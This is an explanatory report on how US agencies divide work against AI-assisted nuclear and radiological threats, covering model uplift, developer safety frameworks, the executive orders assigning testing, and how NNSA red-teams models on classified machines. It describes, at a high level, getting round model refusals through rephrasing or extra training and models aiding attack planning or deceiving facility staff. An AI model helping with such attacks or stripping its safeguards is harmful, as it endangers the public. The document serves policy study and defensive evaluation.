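# US government agencies and the threat of AI-assisted nuclear and radiological weapons: who does what

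## What could AI add to a nuclear or radiological plot?

Several US government agencies work to keep nuclear and radiological weapons away from terrorists and from states that do not already have them. They guard dangerous material, control the sale of specialised equipment, watch for smuggling and investigate suspected plots. Most of this work is decades old, but a newer part addresses the worry that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, might help somebody build or use such a weapon.

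The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy (DOE), is the agency closest to the subject. It looks after the country's nuclear weapons and does much of its work to stop such weapons from spreading, known as nonproliferation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Brandon Williams*, a questionnaire for the man who now runs NNSA, lists weapons, nonproliferation and the disposition of nuclear materials as the programmes the agency's head must be fit to manage. AI became a concern for the agency only recently. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator of NNSA, said there was "a national security imperative" to test whether models produce outputs that carry nuclear or radiological risks.

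### Two kinds of weapon

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so it has to be enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactors and has to be separated from the spent fuel. Both routes take industrial plants, years of work and the budget of a state, so a terrorist group would have to steal the material or get it from someone who already has it.

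Many specialists therefore worry less about terrorists learning how to design a bomb than about them obtaining the fissile material. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) judge that a modern nuclear weapon is likely beyond any non-state group, but think it possible that such a group could make a crude device using information that is already public. If so, the guards and barriers around the material do more to prevent a terrorist bomb than keeping design information secret.

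A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the "dirty bomb", which Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes as a device combining conventional explosives with radioactive material. It involves no chain reaction and needs no enriched uranium. The obstacle is getting a strong enough radioactive source. Weak sources are common, including in household smoke detectors, but would do little harm. Strong ones are found in certain medical, industrial and research machines, whose owners need a licence and must meet security rules. An attack with a strong source could contaminate a district, force people out and be expensive to clean up, but it would do far less damage than a nuclear explosion.

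An attacker could also sabotage a nuclear power plant or a similar site. An attacker who defeated the systems that contain the radiation would not need to bring any radioactive material. Lackner and Kara treat this as turning the facility itself into a radiological weapon, and cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example of what a large release can do.

Unlike terrorists, a government that wants the bomb can build the plants, so it more often lacks equipment, special materials and experienced people. US policy has to deal with both, and a model that is of little use to one might be more useful to the other.

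### Where a government can step in

A plot needs knowledge, equipment, material, a way to move the material and an opportunity to use the weapon. Each of these requirements gives a government a chance to stop the plot.

| Stage | What the government does | Main US agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Keeps weapons secrets secret and tests what AI models give away | DOE and NNSA; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body in the Department of Commerce |
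| Equipment | Licenses exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce |
| Material | Protects weapons-usable material and strong radioactive sources | NNSA for government stocks; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for civil users |
| Movement | Works with other countries against smuggling; looks for material at the border and inside the country | State Department; Department of Homeland Security |
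| Use | Investigates the plot, then finds and disables the device | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), with NNSA's technical teams |

Only the first row mentions AI, though a model could in principle help a plotter at any of the five stages. The defenses in the other rows still apply if the first one fails. A plotter who gets a good explanation from a chatbot still has to obtain material such as plutonium and get past export officers, guards, detectors and police.

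### Uplift, and three ways to supply it

People who study AI misuse use the term "uplift" for what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond what other sources already give. A model that recites a physics textbook has shown knowledge, but it gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also varies with the person. A student may gain a lot from an explanation that a reactor engineer would find trivial, while the engineer may gain from help too advanced for the student.

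The direct way to measure uplift is to give one group a model and another group only ordinary sources, then compare how far each gets with a task. Developers have run such trials for biology. A realistic nuclear trial would produce information that governments classify, so most of the public evidence comes instead from quizzes, expert opinion and analogies from other fields.

The first way a model might provide uplift is by gathering and explaining scattered knowledge. The open literature on nuclear science is vast and technical, and a model can collect the relevant parts, explain them at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions. OpenAI examined this ability in the 2024 system card for its o1 model, the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. It gave o1 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering topics relevant to nonproliferation,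 and the release version beat the older GPT-4o by 20 per cent. A further 87 questions required expert and tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculation. OpenAI also recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists to probe a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Models have improved greatly since o1, but even a higher score on such questions measures only a model's knowledge and doesn't establish whether it would help anyone get further with a real project.

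AI could also help with engineering and procurement. A weapons programme involves checking calculations, tracing faults, ordering parts and dealing with suppliers. Models that write software and carry out long tasks are useful for that kind of work in any field. A state with plants and trained staff could probably exploit this more than a small group. Lackner and Kara raise a related danger, that an adversary might use a model to pose as a trusted supplier to a nuclear facility.

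Finally, a model might help people attack a site that already holds nuclear material, either physically or through its computers. This route has had the most attention in the public literature, partly because of secrecy.

### What nuclear security experts told the AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading AI companies work on safety, held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center in 2025. They brought together AI developers and nuclear security experts, who had previously had little contact. The workshops led to two publications, Lackner and Kara's paper of December 2025 and the Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026). The Forum paid for the workshops and both texts draw on the same discussions, so their agreement should count as one piece of evidence.

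The experts ranked two outcomes highest, the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity usable in a nuclear device and the sabotage of a nuclear facility that severely harms people and the environment. By nuclear material they mainly meant the top category in the international convention on physical protection, which starts at a few kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

This ranking is weaker evidence about weapon design than it first appears, because the workshops never compared help with theft against help with design. The participants had agreed at the outset to leave weapons development aside, since progress there takes deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The experts did have an independent reason for their order, which was that material is the bottleneck regardless of what information a model can provide. The ranking also provides very little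 evidence about dirty bombs, because Lackner and Kara left buildings that house strong radioactive sources out of their scope, though they noted that the same questions apply to those buildings.

Within those limits, the Frontier Model Forum gives a preliminary list of three abilities that "could theoretically" erode existing security barriers. A model could combine scattered public data to reveal weak points, help draw up and refine a plan of attack, and produce convincing false messages that deceive staff or help recruit an insider. All three depend on collecting and making sense of information. The civil nuclear industry has long published a good deal about itself for public accountability. The size of that record gave some protection because few people could work through it, but a model could do so.

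Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying it out. The experts they consulted expected models to help mainly before the attack. At facilities where a breach would be most serious, someone would probably still have to get in physically. On this account, models speed up existing kinds of attack and let less capable people attempt them, rather than creating new kinds.

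Some participants doubted even that, because computers could sift large amounts of data long before the current generation of models, and it was unclear how much the newest ones add. This is a fair objection to the claim about gathering information, but it has less force against the claim about computer attacks, where abilities are changing quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model finds software vulnerabilities better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and that another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, is substantially better still at exploiting them. The 2025 workshops' judgement about computer attacks may therefore already be out of date.

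Lackner and Kara conclude that the burden of acting will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community, mainly because anyone can download and run open-weight models, and a malicious user can easily disable their safeguards. They add that no developer can foresee every way of misusing a model against every facility in the world. The Forum likewise suggests that it may make more sense to stress-test the defences of nuclear sites than to concentrate on what models can do, though it is unsure which industry is better placed to close the gaps. The Forum is an association of AI companies, so this conclusion suits its members. The argument about open-weight models holds regardless of who paid for the meeting, but it does not excuse developers who keep their models on their own servers. Lackner and Kara ask those developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public details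 of sensitive sites.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind all this. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a standing programme, releases material only after expert review, out of concern that publications about AI and nuclear threats might inform attackers or attract their attention.

### What developers disclose

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, their policies on the gravest risks, and these have moved away from treating nuclear risk as a separate category. Anthropic is the clearest example. An earlier edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. As late as February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a section on radiological and nuclear risks, and reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had tested the model before release for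 CBRN and other dangers.

Later that month the company rewrote the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the new version drops radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The company's later documents are consistent with the change. The Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026 has chapters on sabotage by AI systems, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but none on nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force since April, sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage and one for automated research. The automated research threshold gives weapons development as an example of a field where very fast progress could be dangerous,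 but the company's tests for it cover only AI research. The weapons evaluations in the July card for Opus 5 cover only chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI made a similar move earlier. The April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and puts nuclear and radiological risk on a secondary list for further research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework keeps a single threshold for all CBRN weapons, with no separate threshold for nuclear risk.

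A company without a nuclear threshold may still act against nuclear misuse. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had built a filter for concerning nuclear conversations with NNSA and DOE's laboratories, and had deployed it on Claude's traffic. It said that information about nuclear weapons is too sensitive for a private company to assess the risk well alone, which is also why the most informative tests are classified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, mentions extra safeguards for high-risk fields "such as biology and cybersecurity", but doesn't specify whether these fields include nuclear work. The company also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which counts expert-level help with a nuclear or radiological weapon among its catastrophic risks.

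There is a reasonable case for dropping nuclear risk as a separate category. The Forum's experts found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, as some biological and chemical knowledge is, and the abilities that worried them were general ones such as hacking, planning and deception. A company that tests thoroughly for those abilities will detect part of the nuclear risk. But without a nuclear threshold, a developer has no published point at which it must say publicly that a model has become a nuclear danger.

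### Old science, or missing know-how?

These choices reflect a disagreement about what a would-be bomb-maker lacks. On one view, the science is old and largely public, so a model has little to add. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, and governments have declassified a great deal since. In the 1960s, in what became known as the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive without access to secrets. The laboratory judged their design credible. Defenders of this view would stress that the physicists managed this without AI but had no plutonium.

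The opposing view starts from the fact that a design on paper is far from a working device. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists of science, argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons work rests partly on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside someone who has it and can never fully write down. A programme also has to make many specialities fit together, including chemistry, machining and electronics. If these difficulties are what stop people, an AI assistant that answers questions and traces faults could provide help that a library cannot.

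The tacit-knowledge argument is less alarming than it sounds, however, because models learn mainly from recorded material, which captures little of what nobody wrote down. A model may work out some of the missing steps, or it may confidently get them wrong, and a novice is least able to tell the difference. Anthropic's testers found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure.

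Integration is harder to dismiss. The Opus 5 card describes a small biology experiment in which testers asked two models to run a 24-hour protein-design project from start to finish and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5, which scores about as well on many shorter tests, produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs in another science prove nothing about weapons, but they suggest that skill at separate tasks is a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a whole project. They also suggest that in 2026 at least one model sometimes could, when the work was entirely on a computer.

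NNSA's own use of AI bears on the same question. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, told a House subcommittee in April that the agency's role in national security is greater than at any time since the Manhattan Project (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026). In September 2026, he described in the online magazine War on the Rocks how the weapons laboratories had used a commercial frontier model to design Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. The model produced thousands of options from the engineers' specifications, and a supercomputer narrowed them down. Engineers then used the model to refine the remaining designs, and people made the final choice.

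In the same article he denied that outsiders could do anything comparable. He thought that a member of the public who asks a model to design a warhead, or the missile to carry it, should not count on a useful answer. His reasons are that the laboratories run the model under a licence, with guardrails configured for national security work, and on classified machines with no outside connection, so only the government sees the output. These are reasons to think that the laboratories' copy is secure, but they are weaker evidence about the models that the public can use, for which he gives no test results, and no evidence about open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards.

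Aires Tide is better evidence for his view than the reasons he gives. An industry team spent most of a year installing the model at Los Alamos. The design work then required experienced engineers and two of the most powerful computers ever built, and the printing required a machine that weighs more than eight tons. The result was a test vehicle with no nuclear material in it.

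## Which agency was given which task, and do the orders still stand?

Congress gives US agencies their powers through statutes, which last until Congress changes them or they expire. The President directs how agencies use those powers through executive orders, national security memoranda and looser policy plans, and can cancel any of these without Congress. The instructions that address AI and nuclear weapons together have come mainly from Presidents. Joe Biden issued the two most detailed, and Donald Trump had cancelled both by June 2026.

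### The first order, October 2023

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. It gave DOE 270 days to start carrying out a plan to develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce outputs amounting to "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". The order did not require DOE to run the tools on any particular company's model.

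The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and to report to the President. Biden asked for a particular focus on biological weapons, so nuclear weapons were a secondary concern even in this study.

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government. The main exception was Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make companies that trained the largest models report their safety tests to the government. None of the later presidential documents on testing put a comparable duty on developers.

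Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both deadlines had passed by then and DHS had delivered its study, so the rescission could end only ongoing duties.

### How NSM-25 divided the testing

On 24 October 2024, Biden settled who would test which models for what, which the 2023 order had left open, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. Section 3.3 made Commerce, acting through its AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), the main point of contact for AI companies. Commerce would also lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. This testing would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, systems that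 act on their own and other dangers, "not including nuclear risk", where DOE would take the lead.

The memorandum gives no reason for the exception, but secrecy probably explains it. DOE is the main keeper of Restricted Data, the information on nuclear weapons and weapons material that the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret. The White House expected the nuclear tests to use that information along with classified intelligence about threats, and a civilian standards body is poorly suited to handling either.

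DOE was to act mainly through NNSA, which had three deadlines. The first came after 120 days, in February 2025. By then NNSA had to "seek to develop the capability" to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. This required secure computers, automated tests that staff would keep up to date, and an interface for specialists to red-team models by hand, trying to draw out harmful outputs. NNSA also needed technical and legal arrangements for moving models, including company-owned ones, into its facilities.

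The second deadline, after 180 days, fell in April 2025. By then, NNSA had to use the new capability to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more of its abilities. NNSA had 30 days to finish after receiving the model at a suitable classification level, whether or not the model was already public. Testing was voluntary, so the 30-day limit applied only if a company supplied its model.

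NSM-25 required DOE to give the President a written assessment after 270 days, in July 2025, and then at least once a year. Each assessment had to summarise the past twelve months' evaluations, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the test methods were good enough. Trump cancelled the memorandum in June 2026, weeks before the second assessment was due, so DOE was required to produce only one. The memorandum did not require DOE to publish it.

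If any agency concluded that a model could be used to harm public safety significantly, the AI Safety Institute, rather than NNSA, was to convey the finding and any recommendations to the developer. Agencies that tested models also had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. DOE therefore led the nuclear assessment, while Commerce handled relations with the companies. This spared developers from dealing with several agencies at once, but it added a step between the nuclear experts and the developers who could fix the model.

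Other agencies had smaller roles. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, had 120 days to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities. DHS was to advise on chemical and biological tests and continue its work on critical infrastructure, but section 3.3 gave it no role in nuclear testing of models. When they next revised their policies, DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to consider how AI analysis might affect decisions to declassify documents, because AI systems had shown they could extract hidden information from redacted data.

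All three of NNSA's deadlines fell after Trump took office. His January 2025 rescissions did not include NSM-25, which stayed in force for another sixteen months. In 2025, while NNSA still had a written presidential instruction to work on the problem, Anthropic announced a filter it had built with the agency.

### The Action Plan puts Commerce in front

The Trump administration set out its own approach in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. The plan recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies expert in cyber and CBRNE (CBRN plus explosives) risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes the assignment the same way. The plan made no exception for nuclear risk.

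For almost eleven months, two White House documents named different leaders for the same work. The conflict may have been small in practice. CAISI could have run the overall programme while NNSA did the nuclear part, and NSM-25 already required the two to coordinate closely. If they had disagreed, DOE would have had the stronger claim, because NSM-25 was a direct instruction, while the plan was a list of recommended actions with no deadlines for this work.

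The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) welcomed the plan's attention to these weapons and argued that guarding against them requires personnel, expertise and legal authority. A policy plan can call for all three, but only Congress can fund staff or create new legal authority.

### Two documents in June 2026

Trump returned to testing frontier models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Models above a threshold become "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA decides which ones qualify. By the same deadline, the agencies also had to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers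 give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order's test covers only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with a nuclear weapon but had ordinary cyber skills would fall below the threshold. The order does not name DOE, although the lead agencies are to coordinate with others as appropriate. Commerce led the unclassified tests under NSM-25, but under the order it is one of several offices the lead agencies must consult. The order also bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing of new models.

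The cyber test could still help protect nuclear facilities from sabotage through their computers by finding dangerous hacking skills early. Section 4 also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who do it to further another crime. That would include anyone using AI to break into a nuclear site's network.

Critics of the order have concentrated on its cyber process. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review period is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new funding. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and she proposes independent assessors. Her proposal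 would make the cyber results more reliable but would not extend the tests to nuclear risk.

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "hereby rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The "associated guidance" probably includes the rules on government use of AI that the Biden White House had issued alongside NSM-25.

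NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI into the hands of soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and its public text assigns nobody to test models for nuclear or radiological risk. DOE has several other jobs under it:

- helping to plan secure computing facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI
- forming partnerships with companies to protect their most advanced technology, including from distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers
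- applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, a DOE research programme that the White House (2025) set up to work on national challenges in science and technology, including fission and fusion energy
- joining other agencies in exchanges of data and models, and in a common strategy for managing AI risks in national security work

Some of these could be read to cover nuclear testing. The company partnerships may include joint red-teaming, and NNSA staff who meet a developer for that purpose could add nuclear questions. But the partnerships' stated aim is to protect American technology from theft and attack. The memorandum's other testing provisions cover whether the systems the government itself uses are reliable and secure. NSM-25 had also covered the harm that outsiders might do with a model.

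The missing task may be in NSPM-11's classified annex, which Trump promised within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, to deal with "sensitive national security issues". NNSA's testing task would fit that description. But NSM-25 also had a classified annex, and the Biden White House still put NNSA's testing duties in the public text. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new annex restores the task, changes it or leaves it out.

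The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the order and the memorandum together as a turn towards caution, since the administration's earlier directives had avoided such restrictions. That is a reasonable reading for hacking and surveillance, but the public documents moved away from caution on testing AI models for nuclear risks. Now that NSM-25 is no longer in force, the clearest remaining public assignment is the Action Plan's recommendation that CAISI lead this testing, with help from agencies that have nuclear expertise.

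### The Super Intelligence Force and after

Before changing its AI policy, the White House issued Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the instruction covers websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older name is still clearer for following the center's history.

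On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the government should play. The report is due about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

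The White House has released little about the group's charter, so most of what is known comes from press accounts. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the risks the group will examine, including finance, energy infrastructure, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biological threats. Nuclear weapons are not on that list, though energy infrastructure could include nuclear power plants. The charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

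Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the group will look for improvements under existing authorities and treat industry as the main manager of risk. Its work could continue past the 120 days or pass to a government agency. The group could therefore recommend that NNSA resume testing AI models for nuclear risks, but according to this report it has no mandate to create new legal powers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Her complaint applies equally to Biden's documents, which his successor was able to cancel with two actions.

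The group first met in mid-October. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that the group adopted its charter and asked the President's science council for three reviews, on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on the control and accountability of models. The second review could cover nuclear technology, which has both civil and military applications, but nothing in the article suggests that anyone has asked for that.

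The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will protect American AI technology from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, and will work with Clayton. This may help keep hostile governments from obtaining powerful models, but it does not replace the tests that NSM-25 required.

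### What rests on statute

Much of the government's work to counter nuclear weapons never depended on these orders. NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409 both contain a standard clause preserving the authority that the law gives any department or agency. Four statutes matter most here.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it a crime for unauthorised people to make or possess a nuclear weapon, and the FBI investigates suspected breaches. Under the Act, DOE protects Restricted Data, and the NRC licenses civil users of nuclear material and many radioactive sources. The Act still applies when somebody uses an AI model to commit a crime that it defines.

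Congress passed NNSA's founding law, the National Nuclear Security Administration Act, in 1999. The agency's missions under the law include promoting nonproliferation and reducing the global danger from weapons of mass destruction. These missions are broad enough to support testing an AI model for nuclear risk, although Congress wrote them long before anyone thought of doing so.

Title XIX of the Homeland Security Act deals with finding smuggled nuclear and radiological material. Congress rewrote it in December 2018, abolishing the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and giving its work to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office. The 2018 law authorized the new office for only five years, after which Congress had to extend the authorization.

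BIS licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Earlier export controls show that presidential authority can last if each President chooses to renew it. The previous export statute had expired for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, and successive Presidents kept the controls running under emergency powers, which required them to renew the emergency every year.

An agency may continue a task after the order behind it is cancelled, because an order usually tells an agency to use powers it already has. NNSA needs no new permission to test a model that a company lends it, as long as the work fits its statutory missions and its budget. It was already testing Anthropic's models in 2024, months before Biden signed NSM-25.

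Since June 2026, no published order has required NNSA to evaluate a model within 30 days or to send the President a yearly assessment, and none has given DOE the lead over Commerce. If the agency runs short of staff or money, its head can drop the testing without defying any published instruction, and the public might not find out. Lawyers can settle whether NNSA may test models, but the orders don't show whether it still does.

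| Task | Agency | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop tools to evaluate nuclear and other threats from AI | DOE | Executive Order 14110 | Duty ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Study how AI might help people make CBRN weapons | DHS | Executive Order 14110 | Delivered in 2024, before the rescission |
| Lead unclassified testing of models, except for nuclear risk | Commerce, through what is now CAISI | NSM-25 | Duty ended on 5 June 2026 |
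| Test models for nuclear and radiological risk and report yearly to the President | DOE, mainly through NNSA | NSM-25 | Public duty ended on 5 June 2026; NNSA may continue under its statutes; any duty in the NSPM-11 annex is secret |
| Lead evaluation of models for national security risks, including nuclear | CAISI, with expert agencies | AI Action Plan | A recommendation with no force of law |
| Measure advanced cyber capabilities of models | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Executive Order 14409 | In force; does not cover nuclear risk |
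| Help protect advanced AI and apply it to national security | DOE, with other agencies | NSPM-11 | In force |
| Report on AI risks and the government's role | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and charter | Due about 1 February 2027 |
| Protect Restricted Data | DOE | Atomic Energy Act | Unaffected by the rescissions |
| License civil nuclear material and radioactive sources | NRC | Atomic Energy Act | Unaffected by the rescissions |
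| Promote nonproliferation | NNSA | NNSA Act | Unaffected by the rescissions |
| Detect smuggled nuclear and radiological material | DHS | Homeland Security Act, title XIX | Unaffected by the rescissions |
| License exports with civil and military uses | BIS | Export Control Reform Act | Unaffected by the rescissions |

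## How does NNSA test AI models?

A tester has to know the right answers to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and the US government keeps many of them secret. Most of the people who know these secret answers work at three laboratories that NNSA oversees. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers the parts that turn an explosive into a usable weapon. Their weapons scientists hold Q clearances, DOE's permission to see Restricted Data, so they are allowed to read whatever a model produces. Wendin Smith, who ran NNSA's counterterrorism work in 2024, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

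### The office in charge

NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation is responsible for testing AI models. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, the office's scientists help give early warning of threats, and its field teams find and defeat terrorist devices. One of its programmes, Nuclear Threat Science, studies the weapons that terrorists might build or steal. Its staff assess device concepts and materials, run experiments to check their predictions, and exchange technical work with Britain and France. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), which explains a budget request to Congress, the programme also leads NNSA's work on how AI, "and large language models in particular", changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

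The programme is well suited to this work because its staff already had to assess whether designs from other sources would function, and assessing a design from a chatbot is much the same task.

Much of the expertise is at the national laboratories rather than in Washington. Five of them support Nuclear Threat Science, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The counterterrorism office had $98 million for Livermore alone in fiscal year 2026, though that covers all its work there. DOE also wants to "develop and retain" experts who can apply nuclear science to AI. Retaining them may be harder, since AI companies can usually pay more than a government laboratory.

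### What happens in a test

NNSA has not published its procedure. The outline comes from NSM-25 and from Anthropic's descriptions of its work with NNSA on Claude.

First, the developer puts a copy of the model on classified computers. Testers cannot use the developer's ordinary service, because their classified questions would leave the government's network and company staff might read them. The copy includes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the company will want assurance that nobody can steal them. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which already ran classified computing for US agencies. NNSA needs no such arrangement for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it.

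Specialists then question the model by hand. A physicist can follow up a promising answer, rephrase a question that the model refused, or pose as a student. This takes time, and two physicists will try different things, which makes it hard to compare one model with the next. Automated question sets make comparison easier by putting the same questions to each new model, and the scores show whether newer models know more.

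Testers may also give the model extra training, as envisaged in NSM-25, and question it again. A released model refuses many dangerous questions, so testing it unmodified shows what an ordinary user would get. Extra training can remove most of the refusals and add specialised knowledge. Testing the altered model shows how much help someone could get by stealing the weights, getting round the refusals or downloading an open-weight model. When Anthropic announced its work with NNSA, it mentioned red-teaming but not modified models, so it is unclear whether the agency has tested a modified version of Claude.

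The specialists then have to judge whether each answer is correct and whether it would give a plotter real help. Classified records show what was hard in earlier weapons programmes, and intelligence reports may show what a particular group or government still lacks.

Finally, NNSA has to give the developer useful feedback without revealing secrets. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models that NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance. If engineers learn only that a model is too helpful in some broad area, they may block too little, or they may also block ordinary questions about reactors and medicine. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic more information by writing a list of warning signs at a classification level the company's staff could hold. Anthropic built its nuclear filter from that list.

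The AI Safety Institute was the official channel to developers, but NNSA and Anthropic also dealt with each other directly. In a WIRED interview excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, said NNSA was "providing us with feedback".

### Why the marks are secret too

Grading a model's answers can reveal classified information. Suppose public sources give four values for some quantity, only one of which is right, and a model picks one. A reviewer with a clearance who marks the answer correct confirms a secret, and one who marks it wrong narrows the possibilities to the other three. For much the same reason, DOE has long instructed cleared staff neither to confirm nor to deny classified information that appears in public. Publishing a model's scores by topic could also reveal sensitive information, because the scores would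 show which parts of the subject the model has right.

Testers without access to classified information cannot reliably check a model's answers about weapons. From public information alone, CAISI's staff could not tell whether a fluent answer was correct, or whether it supplied missing knowledge that had stopped other people. They can still use unclassified tests to measure how often a model refuses, how well it handles general nuclear engineering, and how good it is at hacking and planning.

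OpenAI faced this limit when it tested o1. It used no classified information in its quizzes and expert red-teaming, and it acknowledged in the system card that a comprehensive assessment would need DOE's help.

### Which models NNSA has tested

NNSA began testing in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic put in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in one. Sonnet was the middle of the three Claude 3 models, and Anthropic was already selling the more capable Opus. NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, so the pilot came too late to affect either release, though it could improve later safeguards.

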